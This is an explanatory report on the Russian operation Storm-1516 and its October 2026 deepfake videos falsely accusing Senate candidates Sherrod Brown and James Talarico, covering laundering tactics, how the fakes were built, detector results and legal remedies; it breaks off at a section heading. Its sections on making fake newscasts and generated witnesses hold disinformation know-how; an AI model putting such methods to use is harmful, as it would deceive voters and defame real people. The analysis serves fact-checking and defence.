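# Russia-linked AI videos against Senate candidates Sherrod Brown and James Talarico, October 2026

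## The two Senate races and the Russian operation called Storm-1516

In the last two weeks before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, fake videos on the social media platform X falsely accused two Democratic Senate candidates of sexual assault. On October 20, an account with few followers posted videos against James Talarico of Texas in which a supposed former student spoke to the camera. On October 26, another account posted a one-minute imitation of a newscast from Cleveland 19, a local television station, targeting Sherrod Brown of Ohio. The Associated Press reported on both cases on the evening of October 27, in a story that the Atlanta radio station 95.5 WSB ran as *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Researchers attribute the videos to a Russian influence operation (an organised, usually covert effort to shift opinion in another country)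 that Microsoft calls Storm-1516. The operation makes fake witness videos and fake news reports.

### The candidates and the calendar

Brown had represented Ohio in the Senate for three terms before losing in 2024. In 2026 he ran for the state's other seat against the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted. The race was rough even without foreign interference. *Ohio Democrat Posts Provocative Viral Ad Dropping F-Bomb* (Rumpf, 2026) describes a September video in which Brown attacked Husted's comments on poverty. In Texas, Talarico, a state legislator, faced Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general. Talarico had once been a schoolteacher, and the forgers based their fake video on that.

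Republicans held both seats and the Senate majority, so a Democratic win in either state would have reduced that majority. According to the Associated Press story carried by MPR News (2026), midterm voters would decide which party controlled Congress the following year.

Russia's main concern was probably Ukraine. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) quotes Darren Linvill, a longtime researcher of foreign propaganda who co-directs Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, as saying that the main issue for Moscow "is and has to be Ukraine". After seeing a classified report, Rep. Jim Himes and Sen. Mark Warner, both Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, said that Russia opposes candidates of either party who have backed Ukraine. The fabrications NPR describes, however, targeted Democrats, and included fake news reports of corruption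 and messages about the party turning away from Israel.

The fake videos about both candidates appeared after early voting had begun. In Texas, early voting opened on October 19 and the first videos against Talarico went up a day later, according to YAC News's *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). In Ohio, early voting was under way by October 9 at the latest. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) gives the timestamp of the earliest post of the Brown clip as October 26 at 6:58 p.m. UTC, eight days before election day.

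### How Storm-1516 got its name

Linvill and Patrick Warren, the other director of the Clemson hub, spent months of 2023 tracing false stories about Ukraine to their sources. In one, a woman posing as an employee of the Cartier shop in New York claimed in an online video that September that Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, had spent more than a million dollars there. In early October the website of The Nation, a Nigerian newspaper, ran the story as news. Other African sites also carried it, and it spread on social media.

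The two professors call this "narrative laundering", meaning spreading a false story while hiding who started it. In Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian 'narrative laundering'*, they compare it with a Soviet effort in the 1980s that planted a fictitious letter in an Indian newspaper to suggest that the United States had created the AIDS virus. Linvill thought the strategy had stayed the same while new tools made it faster, easier and cheaper.

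The hub released its findings in December 2023. In *Writers of the Storm*, Warren, Linvill and colleagues (2024) trace the campaign back to at least August 2023 and credit Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center with its commonly used name, Storm-1516.

The name Storm-1516 was meant to be temporary. Microsoft uses "Storm" and a four-digit number for a cluster of hostile activity that its analysts are still investigating. Once they have high confidence about who is behind it, they give the group a permanent name, which for influence operations ends in "Flood". Microsoft's public list now has an entry for Neva Flood, of Russian origin, with Storm-1516 as an alternative name, but it also keeps a separate entry for Storm-1516. The French government's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) dates the renaming to March 2025 in its report on the operation. Journalists and most researchers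 still use the old name.

The new name, Neva Flood, covers more than the old one because Microsoft also applies it to CopyCop. French investigators treat CopyCop as a distinct network, closely entangled with Storm-1516. John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in exile in Russia, manages its more than 290 websites, which pose as news outlets. Most of the sites are filled with real press articles reworded by generative AI, and some use the names of defunct local newspapers. Whether CopyCop is part of Storm-1516 or a supplier to it affects any estimate of the operation's size.

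### What VIGINUM counted

The fullest public count of Storm-1516 operations comes from VIGINUM, the French agency within the SGDSN that monitors foreign interference online. It documented 77 operations between August 2023 and March 5, 2025. Each operation consists of one false story and the effort to spread it, which can involve dozens of posts. The French Foreign Ministry (2025) repeated the figure in *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* on May 6, 2025, the day VIGINUM published it.

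Of the 77 operations, 35 aimed to damage Ukraine, its leaders or the people around them. The most common theme was theft of Western aid, with 14 operations claiming that President Volodymyr Zelensky or his circle had bought yachts, villas, a casino or other luxuries. The other 42 operations targeted Western politicians, elections and the exiled Russian opposition. At least 20 concerned particular votes, including the European and French elections of 2024 and the German election of February 2025. At least 12 concerned the American presidential election. In the SGDSN report's assessment, the operators put more resources into that election than into the others.

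Other researchers have counted narratives, claims or videos. *Russian influence operations intensified ahead of Election Day* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that Clemson had found at least 52 false narratives by early October 2024. For NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sources, Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026) counted 30 false claims against France and Germany, most of them apparently meant to discredit Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz as American money for Ukraine dried up. *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*, in The Ukrainian Week, cites a Microsoft figure of more than 1,000 AI-generated videos in the first three months of 2026.

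Nobody can add these numbers together or calculate a growth rate from them, because a narrative may come with one video or with fifty. They do show that the operation did not fade after 2024. In July 2026, DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) still ranked it among the most active of Russia's influence operations.

### The usual method

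Storm-1516 usually works in three steps. An account with no visible tie to Russia posts the fake, outlets that look like independent news repeat it, and larger networks push it towards the intended audience.

The operators have mostly used throwaway accounts for the first step, opening or buying each one for a single story. The SGDSN report found such accounts in 45 of the 77 operations, including the first 17, across YouTube, X, TikTok and at least three other platforms. The account typically belongs to an invented whistle-blower, and the operators set up some of these characters in advance. An X account for "Jules Vincent", an invented French freelance journalist, posted about ecology for twelve days in November 2023 before a YouTube account in the same name released a video about Zelensky and toxic waste.

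Since March 2024, the operators have increasingly turned to real people with their own audiences. The American behind one X account, AlphaFox, admitted that the pro-Kremlin propagandist Simeon Boikov had paid him $100 to post a fake video about Haitian immigrants voting illegally. Boikov had paid him about ten times before. In at least 18 other cases, the story first appeared on CopyCop's own sites or accounts.

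The second step is the laundering that the Clemson professors described, which VIGINUM confirmed in at least half of the operations. The outlets are mostly real ones in Africa and the Middle East. At least seven of the articles carried a label such as "sponsored", and The South African, a news site, acknowledged receiving about 620 euros from an intermediary for one of them. The step takes very little time. For example, a false story about the German foreign minister's behaviour on a trip to Nigeria appeared on a throwaway YouTube account on July 29, 2024. The Nigerian Daily Post published it on July 30, and from July 31 other accounts were sharing it and citing the Nigerian article.

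The last stage is amplification, which is any reposting of a message by other accounts, coordinated or not, so that more people see it. CopyCop's sites publish the story, sometimes on more than a hundred domains at once. Pro-Russian commentators writing in several languages also post it, as do English-language X accounts whose owners VIGINUM believes are probably paid. NewsGuard also found at least 194 inauthentic users who planted the stories in the comment sections of outlets such as Fox News and the Daily Mail. Russian state media and ordinary users then spread the story further. VIGINUM considers most of this later reposting opportunistic, meaning that the operators don't pay for it.

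The operation has never followed this sequence strictly. The French investigators saw less laundering when a known influencer posted the fake first, presumably because the influencer's name already made it credible. The October 2026 videos also seem to have skipped the foreign newspaper. NPR reported that in Texas, a month-old X account posted the fakes and large accounts shared one of them about twelve hours later. The Ohio fake already looked like a local news report, so it depended less on a real outlet for credibility.

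### The fakes of 2024

Storm-1516 had tried similar material in the 2024 American election, but it turned to the Democratic ticket late. Defense One's *How a Kremlin-linked group is trying to sway American votes* (2024) describes the group switching over a few months from fake stories about Ukraine to attacks on Kamala Harris, who became the Democratic nominee that summer.

The first big success was a false story about a car accident. In clips that circulated from September 4, 2024, a woman claimed that Harris had struck her with a car in 2011 and driven off. The story was attributed to KBSF San Francisco News, a television station that did not exist. VIGINUM ties the fake station's web address to CopyCop with high confidence. According to Salon's *Russia was behind a viral video*, the site soon disappeared, but social media accounts had already picked up the story, which drew 7 million views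 on X. Microsoft identified Storm-1516 as the producer within weeks.

The second case is the closer precedent for what happened to Talarico. Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota and Harris's running mate, had taught at Mankato West High School before entering politics. On October 16, 2024, twenty days before the election, an X account in the name of a real former student of that school posted a video in which a man falsely accused Walz of sexual assault. Several days earlier, another X account had posted supposed documents making the same accusation. The real former student told The Washington Post that he was not the man in the video and had never met Walz. US officials publicly blamed Russia before election day.

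Experts disagreed about how the operators made the Walz video. VIGINUM calls it a probable deepfake, a video in which AI makes a real person seem to say or do something they did not, and suggests that the face may have come from photographs on the man's social media accounts. Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated media then at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that he believed an impostor had played the part without any use of AI, which he called a "cheap fake". Linvill and a researcher at another institute also thought the man in the video was an actor. Both explanations may be partly right, since by 2026 Linvill was describing real actors with AI-swapped faces as a hallmark of Storm-1516.

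The operation has repeatedly made sexual accusations against politicians. Linvill told CBS at the time that it favoured suggestions of sexual deviance, and within weeks of the American election Storm-1516 was falsely accusing Robert Habeck, the German Greens' candidate for chancellor, of sexual assault. Walz and Talarico had both been teachers, and in both cases the forgers chose a former student as the accuser and released the video in the second half of October. These similarities are a good reason to suspect the same people, but they don't prove it, because the Walz video had made national news and anyone could have copied the formula.

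### Matryoshka, the other operation

Russian fakes also targeted others besides Talarico and Brown that autumn, and news reports often describe Storm-1516 alongside a second operation. This is Matryoshka, also known as Operation Overload, which floods platforms with short fake clips bearing the logos of real news outlets. In early September 2026 Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, warned of AI-generated clips on X in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other celebrities appeared to tell Americans not to vote for Democrats. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) covers both these clips and the Talarico videos but attributes them to separate networks.

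Matryoshka and Storm-1516 differ most in how they reach people. Matryoshka depends on bots, and much of its apparent audience is fake. Meduza cites a Bloomberg investigation that found clips gaining up to 200,000 views in the first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. Storm-1516 also uses bots, but it recruits or pays people with real followers too. It puts more work into each story, adding a named witness, a plausible setting and sometimes an actor.

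Storm-1516 and Matryoshka are harder to tell apart from the fakes alone. Both attacked Harris in 2024, and both imitate news organisations. The Brown clip, with its Cleveland 19 branding, could at first glance pass for Matryoshka's work. Lead Stories reports that NewsGuard attributed it to Storm-1516 after examining its format and the pattern of accounts that spread it. Microsoft also lists the two operations separately, with its own Russian entry for Oka Flood, formerly Storm-1679, the group that researchers generally equate with Matryoshka.

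## How the fake videos were made

The Brown clip is mostly ordinary video editing with an AI-generated voice, while in the Talarico clips AI seems to have produced the whole speaker, both face and voice. Another fake, which appeared on October 28 and targeted the Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, seems to use the same method as the Brown clip.

### The newscast about Brown

The Brown clip opens with a few seconds of real footage of a news anchor at Cleveland 19 (WOIO). Lead Stories' *FAKE Cleveland 19 Report* (2026) traces the footage to an October 21 broadcast that the station had posted on its YouTube channel. In the real segment, which was unrelated to Brown, the anchor was introducing a reporter with the latest on an attack ad against Amy Acton, a candidate for governor of Ohio.

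Both versions begin with the words "Also breaking now, we're learning more about the". In the real broadcast, the anchor goes on to the attack ad, while in the fake, an AI-generated voice continues with a false story about Brown. The opening was easy to reuse because almost any news item can follow it. It may also have helped that the anchor was already introducing a campaign controversy.

The transcript doesn't show whether the operators kept the anchor's real voice for those eight words. They could have kept the original audio and switched to the synthetic voice at the ninth word, which would give viewers a few seconds of a voice they may recognize but risk an audible join. They could also have muted the footage and used the synthetic voice throughout, which would avoid the join but require matching the new voice to the anchor's lips.

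After the eighth word, the speaker's lips don't match the fake audio, because they go on forming words about Acton. The forgers got around this by showing pictures instead. According to the Associated Press story carried by MPR News, the video includes pictures of former staff, including Haya Akbik, who interned for Brown several years ago and says the claims attributed to her are made up. With a voice-over, the forgers didn't have to match the audio to anyone's lips, and viewers are used to voice-overs in real newscasts.

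The forgers also kept the station's on-screen graphics, including the time and temperature in the lower right corner. These details make the clip look authentic, especially to someone in Cleveland who knows the station. They also tie it to a specific moment in the real broadcast, which aired on October 21, five days before the fake came out.

The false script follows the conventions of local news. It gives a number of accusers, attributes statements to former employees and offers a reason why nobody reported anything at the time. A viewer who looks for an old complaint and finds none has therefore already heard an excuse for its absence. The excuse doesn't explain the lack of news coverage, however. Lead Stories searched the station's website, Google News and Yahoo News and found no report of any such accusations. If a Cleveland station had broken this story about a Senate candidate a week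 before the election, its website would have carried it.

Lead Stories then ran the first nine seconds of the fake through Hive Moderation's AI-content detector, which estimates how likely it is that AI made a picture, video or voice. It gave an 88.4 percent likelihood that the speech was AI-generated. That figure may have been lower because of the clip chosen. If the forgers did keep the anchor's real voice for the first eight words, which take about three seconds to say, around a third of the tested audio was genuine. Repeating the test from the ninth word onwards would check this.

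Hany Farid, who examined the Walz video in 2024 and now teaches at Dartmouth College, analysed both October fakes for the Associated Press. He concluded that AI had probably generated or manipulated each one, and called the one about Brown a "fairly low-tech fake". The forgers needed AI only for the voice, and the rest required only basic editing software.

They had used synthetic voices before. In November 2024, a video attributed to Storm-1516 showed a supposed informant, allegedly a former aide to Arizona's secretary of state, claiming that the state planned to rig the election for Kamala Harris. Thompson (2024), in *FAKE Video Does NOT Show Actual Insider*, reports that the informant's audio was AI-generated. The Brown clip presented the same kind of voice in a more trustworthy setting, a station that viewers in northern Ohio already knew. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*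 reports that this tactic of imitating trusted news outlets grew 850 percent in one year in Russian disinformation against the West.

### The newscast about Jackson

On October 28, two days after the Brown clip, an account on X posted a fake report imitating WABI, a Maine television station. It falsely claimed that Troy Jackson, the Democrat running against Senator Susan Collins, had threatened staff with violence. Like the Brown clip, it used staff as the supposed source, who are plausible witnesses to what a politician does in private.

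For Lead Stories' *FAKE WABI-TV 5 Video Falsely Claims Troy Jackson Threatened To Cut Staff* (2026), Ed Payne ran the clip through the same Hive tool, which gave a 99.1 percent likelihood that the speech was AI-generated, but only 12.3 percent for the video. The station, which disowned the clip, also thought the voice was synthetic.

One would expect such a split from the Brown method, which runs a synthetic voice over real footage and ordinary pictures, but it doesn't prove that the makers of the Jackson clip worked in exactly the same way. Lead Stories could compare the Brown fake with the broadcast it came from, whereas a low score for the picture only suggests that AI didn't generate the images. They could have come from a WABI broadcast, a photo archive or a graphics program.

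### The man in the Talarico videos

The videos against Talarico have no anchor. In two of them, a man speaks directly to the camera, as if making a confession, and says he is a former pupil.

The forgers used accurate background details that a suspicious viewer could check. The accompanying post named Rhodes Middle School in San Antonio and the year 2012, and Talarico did teach English and language arts there from 2011 to 2013. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) cites a January 2026 Texas Tribune article to confirm his time at the school, and the forgers could also have read that article. The account used the name of a real former pupil of Talarico's, Zyon Lewis.

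The real Lewis told Lead Stories that he was not the man in the video, and he thinks someone made it from pictures and posts taken from his Facebook account. *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake* (Ravitch, 2026) reprints a fact check in which Clemson researcher Darren Linvill similarly says that the operators generated the video to look like a real man who has an account on another platform.

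Lead Stories put both clips through Hive's tool, which rated the first 99.1 percent likely to be AI-generated and the second 99.8 percent. The tool also classed the voice as AI-generated. The fact-checkers listed several faults that a viewer could notice without any software:

- The movements of the lips and face don't fully match the sound.
- The man's body and the background stay unusually still.
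- The blinking, eye movements and facial expressions look artificial.
- The voice is monotone and sounds synthetic.

This combination fits a common way of making such videos, in which a program animates a photograph of a face to match a voice recording. The program generates the mouth movements, and small timing errors put the lips out of step with the words. The shoulders and background often stay much as they were in the photograph. With Lewis's Facebook pictures and a synthetic voice, the forgers would have had everything this method requires. The faults don't identify the program, because other tools can leave similar traces.

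Another possibility is that an actor performed the speech and the forgers replaced his face. Linvill has described that combination as a hallmark of Storm-1516, and a swapped face could also produce a high detector score and odd expressions. The still body counts against this, since a person telling a painful story to a camera normally shifts, breathes and moves his shoulders. So does the synthetic voice, because an actor could have spoken the lines. Farid also thought AI had probably generated the Talarico video. Graphika, a firm that tracks influence operations, judged both clips "very likely" deepfakes, according to YAC News, but that term covers both face swaps and wholly generated people. Overall, the evidence that AI made the face is very strong, and the evidence that no actor took part is good but less complete.

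If there was no actor, the operation had changed its method since 2024. PolitiFact reported at the time that some of the videos in the weeks before that year's election used actors, and Linvill says the man in the Walz video was a paid actor from West Africa. An actor costs money, must be found and briefed, and may talk about the job later. Unlike an actor, a generated speaker can have the face of the person whose name he uses, so a viewer who compares the video with that person's social media profile will see a resemblance.

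The Talarico fake was still well short of the best AI could do in 2026. In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee had released an online ad in which a deepfake of Talarico himself talked to the camera for more than a minute. Daniel Dale of CNN quotes an expert who noticed a slight mismatch between sound and picture but otherwise found it "hyper-realistic". Lewis called the October video "very bad AI". Source material may explain part of the difference, since there are many hours of good footage of a Senate candidate, while the forgers may have had only a few photographs of Lewis. The operators may also have decided that a rough video was good enough for people scrolling on a phone.

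### What the detector scores show

Lead Stories used the same tool on all four clips, but the numbers describe different things.

| Clip | Material tested | Speech | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Nine seconds from the start | 88.4% | – |
| Talarico, first video | The video | Classed as AI-generated | 99.1% |
| Talarico, second video | The video | Classed as AI-generated | 99.8% |
| Jackson | The video | 99.1% | 12.3% |

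The 99.1 percent figure appears twice, once for the picture of a man in Texas and once for a voice in Maine. Hive labels the two Talarico scores "AI-Generated Image", so they don't cover the sound. The table also doesn't show that the Brown clip is less fake than the others.

The Jackson clip best shows why a detector has to test sound and picture separately, since a forger may replace only the sound. The picture scored just 12.3 percent, so someone who checked only that might have taken the report for a real one. A single score for the whole clip could also have been misleading. The average of 12.3 and the voice's 99.1 is 55.7, which looks inconclusive despite the strong evidence that the voice was fake.

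Developers train a detector on many real and AI-made examples, and its score reflects how closely a new clip resembles the AI-made ones. The Brown clip's score of 88.4 percent doesn't mean that 88.4 percent of the speech is artificial, and it isn't necessarily the probability that the clip is fake. That probability also depends on how common fakes are among the clips people test.

The chance that a flagged clip is actually fake depends heavily on how many of the tested clips are fake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector catches 95 percent of synthetic voices and wrongly flags 2 percent of real ones. If it tests 10,000 clips of ordinary television and 100 are fake, it flags 95 of the fakes but also 198 of the 9,900 real clips, so only about a third of the flagged clips are fake. If half of the 10,000 clips are fake, it flags 4,750 fakes and 100 real clips, so about 98 percent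 of the flagged clips are fake. Lead Stories was much closer to the second case because it tested clips that were already suspicious for other reasons, while a platform that scanned every upload would be closer to the first.

Even a perfect AI detector couldn't determine whether a story is true. A station could use a synthetic voice to read an accurate report, and the Republican ad was AI-generated but not made by a foreign operation. If the Walz video showed a human impostor and no AI, as Farid told CBS News, a detector should have given it a low score, but the accusation would still have been false.

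A low score has become weaker evidence. In Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), broadcast in July, Farid said that deepfakes had become good enough to evade detection tools he had created. Bassett (2026), in *Dartmouth's Hany Farid Confronts the Rise of AI-Generated Fakes*, a profile published the day after the first Talarico videos, describes his work as a race against technology that makes it harder than ever to tell what is real. General-purpose chatbots are no substitute for a detector. NewsGuard tested three leading chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, on videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and they failed to recognise the videos as AI-made in 78 to 95 percent of the prompts.

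### How the two methods compare

The fake newscast is the easier of the two to make. It takes a recent broadcast with a suitable opening line, some pictures, a script and a voice generator. The forger doesn't have to animate a face, and the result is convincing mainly because of the station's graphics and familiar anchor. The method is easy to repeat in another state, because local stations put their broadcasts online every day.

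The method's main weakness is that the original broadcast still exists. Anyone who finds it can play it beside the fake, and better voice generation will not make that comparison less damaging. A forger could make the original harder to find by cropping out the clock or using older footage, but the clip would then look less like that day's news. The station can also check its own records and disown the report, as WABI did within a day.

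Faking a witness takes more preparation. The forger has to find a real person with a connection to the candidate and enough public photographs to copy, then generate a face and a voice that work together. But fact-checkers cannot expose the fake by finding the original footage, because there is none. The absence of news reports is also weaker evidence of a fake when the speaker is supposedly coming forward for the first time.

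Visible faults in the Talarico clips and the detector helped expose the fakes, but better software will make both less useful. The surest way to expose such a video is to call the person it supposedly shows, as Lead Stories did when it reached Lewis by phone the day after the clips appeared. A forger could avoid that call by inventing a pupil, but then a search for the name would find no such person.

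## The people whose names and pictures were used

The real Zyon Lewis had already watched the video that used his name when Lead Stories phoned him on October 21. He said that he was not the man in it, that the accusation was false ("Not even close"), and that Talarico had been "a great teacher". He said he had never seen Talarico behave oddly toward any pupil. Lewis guessed that someone had taken pictures and posts from his Facebook account. That is plausible, because the fact-checkers were able to find the account and link to it, and a stranger could have found it too. Matching the generated face to a particular photograph would settle the question.

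Haya Akbik, the former Brown intern, faced a similar problem. In an Associated Press report carried by MPR News, she calls the claims the fake newscast attributed to her "completely made up" and says the clip harms both her and Brown. "It's my name, it's my reputation," she said. Viewers will think she is a victim if they believe the clip, and may think she is a liar if they don't. To correct either impression, she had to link her name to the false story again, this time in the national news.

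The Associated Press quotes none of the other former staff, nor the anchor whose footage opens the clip. Their silence is no evidence for the accusation. Someone named in such a story has good reason not to draw more attention to it, and a former intern doesn't have a press office to answer for her, as a television station does. After the similar fake about Troy Jackson in Maine, WABI's general manager, Kim Petry, said the clip "was not produced, aired, or authorized by WABI", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

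Talarico's campaign did not immediately respond to Lead Stories. Its spokesperson, JT Ennis, later told the Associated Press that powerful people were slandering the candidate with "AI deepfakes, foreign bots, and conspiracy theories". A denial from the supposed accuser is much stronger evidence than one from the candidate, because voters expect a candidate to deny an accusation.

### Why the forgers used real people

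A viewer who checked the background details of the Talarico videos would have found them accurate. *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026) reports that even the pupil was real and had been in Talarico's class. Only the accusation was false, and a viewer could not have confirmed that with a search engine.

These checks are weak evidence, even though they feel like confirmation. A real accuser would have attended the school, but a competent forger would also choose somebody who had, so the true details fit both explanations about equally well. They rule out only a careless forger who invented a pupil or got the dates wrong.

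*Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, reports that someone opened the account in September with Lewis's name and photo and then waited a month. This also made the account look more plausible than a new one. Shalev adds that San Antonio police had no record of a complaint. That alone would prove little, since many real victims never go to the police, and Lewis's own denial is far more important.

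Lewis recalled having Talarico as a teacher in fifth grade, while Shalev describes the man in the video as speaking of his sixth-grade teacher. Texas middle schools usually start in sixth grade, so the video may have the right grade and Lewis may be off by a year. Reporters can expect small slips like this from a real witness, and they don't weaken his denial.

It makes little difference to the person whose name is used in such a video whether the face was made with software or was an actor's. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, describes the 2024 Walz video as a case of stolen identity, even though its editors concluded that the video's makers had not used AI.

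Using a real person's identity also makes a forgery easier to disprove, because reporters can contact that person. The Talarico videos relied entirely on testimony attributed to Lewis, so the real Lewis's denial left them without an accuser. The Brown clip was harder to disprove this way because it claimed several accusers and didn't name them all, so reporters couldn't contact every one. Akbik's denial disproves the claims attributed to her and shows that the makers were willing to invent testimony. The evidence that the whole report is fake comes from the original broadcast and the synthetic voice.

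The forgers must have known that reporters would contact the real people, since The Washington Post had reached the real former pupil in the Walz case. They probably accepted the risk because a denial takes time. Lewis's denial came a day after the first post, and Akbik's appeared within two days of the Brown clip. People were already voting in both states, and many who saw a video would never see the correction.

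### Complaints to the platform

Akbik told the Associated Press that the clip showed why it was important for Congress to regulate "AI slop on the internet". Some remedies already existed, and the quickest was a complaint to X, whose rules forbid impersonation and misleading synthetic media. Lewis had the simpler case because the account used his name, so he mainly had to prove who he was. The account that posted the Brown clip didn't pretend to be Akbik, so a complaint from her would have required a moderator to decide that an apparent news report was false.

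X took down the original posts, but copies survived, and a complaint about one post doesn't automatically remove others. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. It doesn't cover a video of a clothed man making a false accusation.

Copyright law provides another way to get a clip removed, though it helps the television station more than the people pictured. A broadcaster normally owns its footage and can send the platform a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. A platform that removes the material promptly keeps its protection from liability for the user's infringement. The user can object, but only by giving a name and address and accepting the jurisdiction of an American court, which a covert operator is unlikely to do. If the user does object,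 the platform must still wait at least ten business days before restoring the material, which for a clip posted on October 26 would have been after the election.

A defendant could argue that using a few seconds of the station's footage is fair use, but that defence is weak for a clip meant to pass as the station's own news. Akbik and Lewis have weaker copyright claims than the station. The copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, so Lewis might own the rights to his selfies but not to a friend's picture of him. It is also less clear that an AI-generated video legally copies a photograph when it reproduces only the face.

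### Defamation and likeness

Brown and Talarico could sue for defamation, which requires a false statement of fact that damages a person's reputation. As public figures, they would have to prove what American courts call actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. That would be easy to prove against the forger, because someone who invents a witness knows the testimony is false. It would be much harder to prove against an ordinary user who believed the video.

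Akbik and Lewis have a less obvious defamation claim, since the videos accuse someone else. But the Supreme Court recognised in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) that an invented quotation can injure the person it is attributed to. Showing Akbik making a false accusation could make her look dishonest. As private individuals, she and Lewis would also generally have to prove less fault than a senator would, though a court might treat the subject as a matter of public concern and limit the damages they could recover without proving actual malice.

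The tort of false light is a closer fit. It covers publicity that gives a highly offensive and false impression of someone. Ohio's supreme court accepted this claim in 2007, but the Texas supreme court rejected it in 1994. Two people with almost the same complaint could therefore have different rights, because which state's law applies would depend largely on where they live.

Likeness claims would probably be hard to win. Ohio's right-of-publicity statute protects a name or picture with commercial value against commercial use, and a former intern's name normally has no such value. Texas courts recognise a claim for appropriating someone's name or likeness, but the plaintiff must show that the defendant took it for its value and gained from it. Lewis could argue that his identity had value to the forgers because he had been Talarico's pupil, but that would stretch a doctrine that courts have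 mostly applied to advertising and similar uses.

None of these claims works well against X. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, neither a provider nor a user of an online service counts as the publisher of information that somebody else supplied. Because the law covers users, it can also protect a person who merely reposts the video. It doesn't protect what that person adds, so an influencer who writes that a candidate committed a crime is responsible for those words.

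### The Texas deepfake law and its limits

Texas passed an early law against election deepfakes in 2019. The law makes it a crime to create a deceptive video of a real person doing something that never happened and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The penalty is up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $4,000. The person in the video doesn't have to be the candidate, so a fake video of Lewis could fit the definition.

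The Talarico videos appeared 14 days before the election, within the law's 30-day period. But the law covers only state races, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams, and Talarico was running for the US Senate. Bills to drop the 30-day limit and require disclosure of AI in paid political content had some support from both parties but failed in the Republican-controlled legislature.

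Even in a state race, the timing of an ad can keep the law from applying. *Candidate Vikki Goodwin reports Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick to law enforcement* (Koithan, 2026) describes how Goodwin, a Democrat, reported the Republican lieutenant governor in Travis County over a deepfake ad. The story is dated September 22, six weeks before the election, and the 30-day period began on October 4. The law would apply only if someone published or distributed the ad again after that date, though the authorities could at least question Goodwin's opponent.

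The law also requires the same person to create the video and cause its publication, so a user who only shares the finished fake commits no offence under it. It may be unconstitutional as well. In 2024 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals struck down a neighbouring provision, on campaign messages that misrepresent their source, because it restricted too much political speech. Anyone charged over a deepfake would probably cite that ruling.

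Texas's older law on online impersonation may suit Lewis's case better. It forbids using another person's name or persona without consent to post on a social networking site, if the aim is to harm, defraud, intimidate or threaten anyone. It has no 30-day limit and applies regardless of which office a candidate seeks. Two Texas appeals courts upheld it against free-speech challenges in 2016. An account that posed as Lewis to accuse his former teacher looks close to what the law forbids, though prosecutors would have to find whoever ran it.

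### Ohio and federal law

Ohio law offered less protection. In mid-2025 the state still had no specific law on election deepfakes, although legislators had proposed several. It once had a law against knowingly false statements about candidates, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2016 in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*. The court accepted that the state had an interest in fair elections but objected, in part, that the law covered even trivial falsehoods and let complaints continue past election day.

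Regulating the platforms instead has proved hard in California. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked a state law requiring large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, finding that it conflicted with Section 230. X and other companies had challenged the law. The judge also struck down a companion law on distributing such material, on free-speech grounds.

In Congress, the bipartisan Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban the knowing use of AI-generated audio or video of a federal candidate to deceive voters or raise money. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that the bill was still in committee. It would cover federal races, which the Texas law does not. But the AI-generated person in the October Talarico clips was Lewis, not the candidate, and the Brown clip used a synthetic voice for a newsreader. A ban limited to fake recordings of candidates might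 not cover either, and a ban limited to AI would not cover an actor like the one who probably appeared in the Walz video.

### When the maker is anonymous and abroad

A person can sue an unknown "John Doe" and ask the court to order X to hand over account records. This takes weeks or months, and the records may lead only to a disposable email address and a connection that hides the user's location. Ohio and Texas normally allow just one year to sue for defamation. If the plaintiff identified someone in Russia and won, an American court would have no practical way to make the defendant pay unless he or she had assets within its reach.

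A defamation suit by Akbik against the Russian government would fail sooner, even with proof that Moscow ordered a video. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which governs when American courts can hear cases against other countries, allows some injury claims but expressly excludes libel and slander.

Criminal charges have the same weakness, because Russia doesn't extradite its citizens. In February 2018 American prosecutors indicted 13 Russians over interference in the 2016 election, charging some of them with identity theft for using real Americans' details. The indictment made their names and methods public, but none of the 13 stood trial.

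Americans who spread such material are easier to hold accountable. Earlier in October 2026, a different false story claimed that Talarico was in a mental hospital. *After backlash, some right-wing influencers apologize for spreading 'lie' about Talarico* (Koithan, 2026) reports that video evidence refuted the story and that some people who had shared it apologised. Another promoter cancelled an interview, saying his lawyer had told him to avoid the press, according to Raw Story's *James Talarico hoax promoter pulls back from interviews amid 'legal hot water'* (2026). These people had reputations to protect and could expect legal threats, while the operator of the fake Lewis account could lose little more than the account.

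## How the videos spread on X and into chatbot answers

The account in Zyon Lewis's name posted the false accusation against Talarico at 3:10 p.m. UTC on October 20, or 10:10 a.m. in San Antonio. The time comes from the post's identification number, which X generates partly from the time of posting. Anyone with the link to a post can therefore work out when it appeared, even after X has removed it.

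### The first day of the Talarico videos

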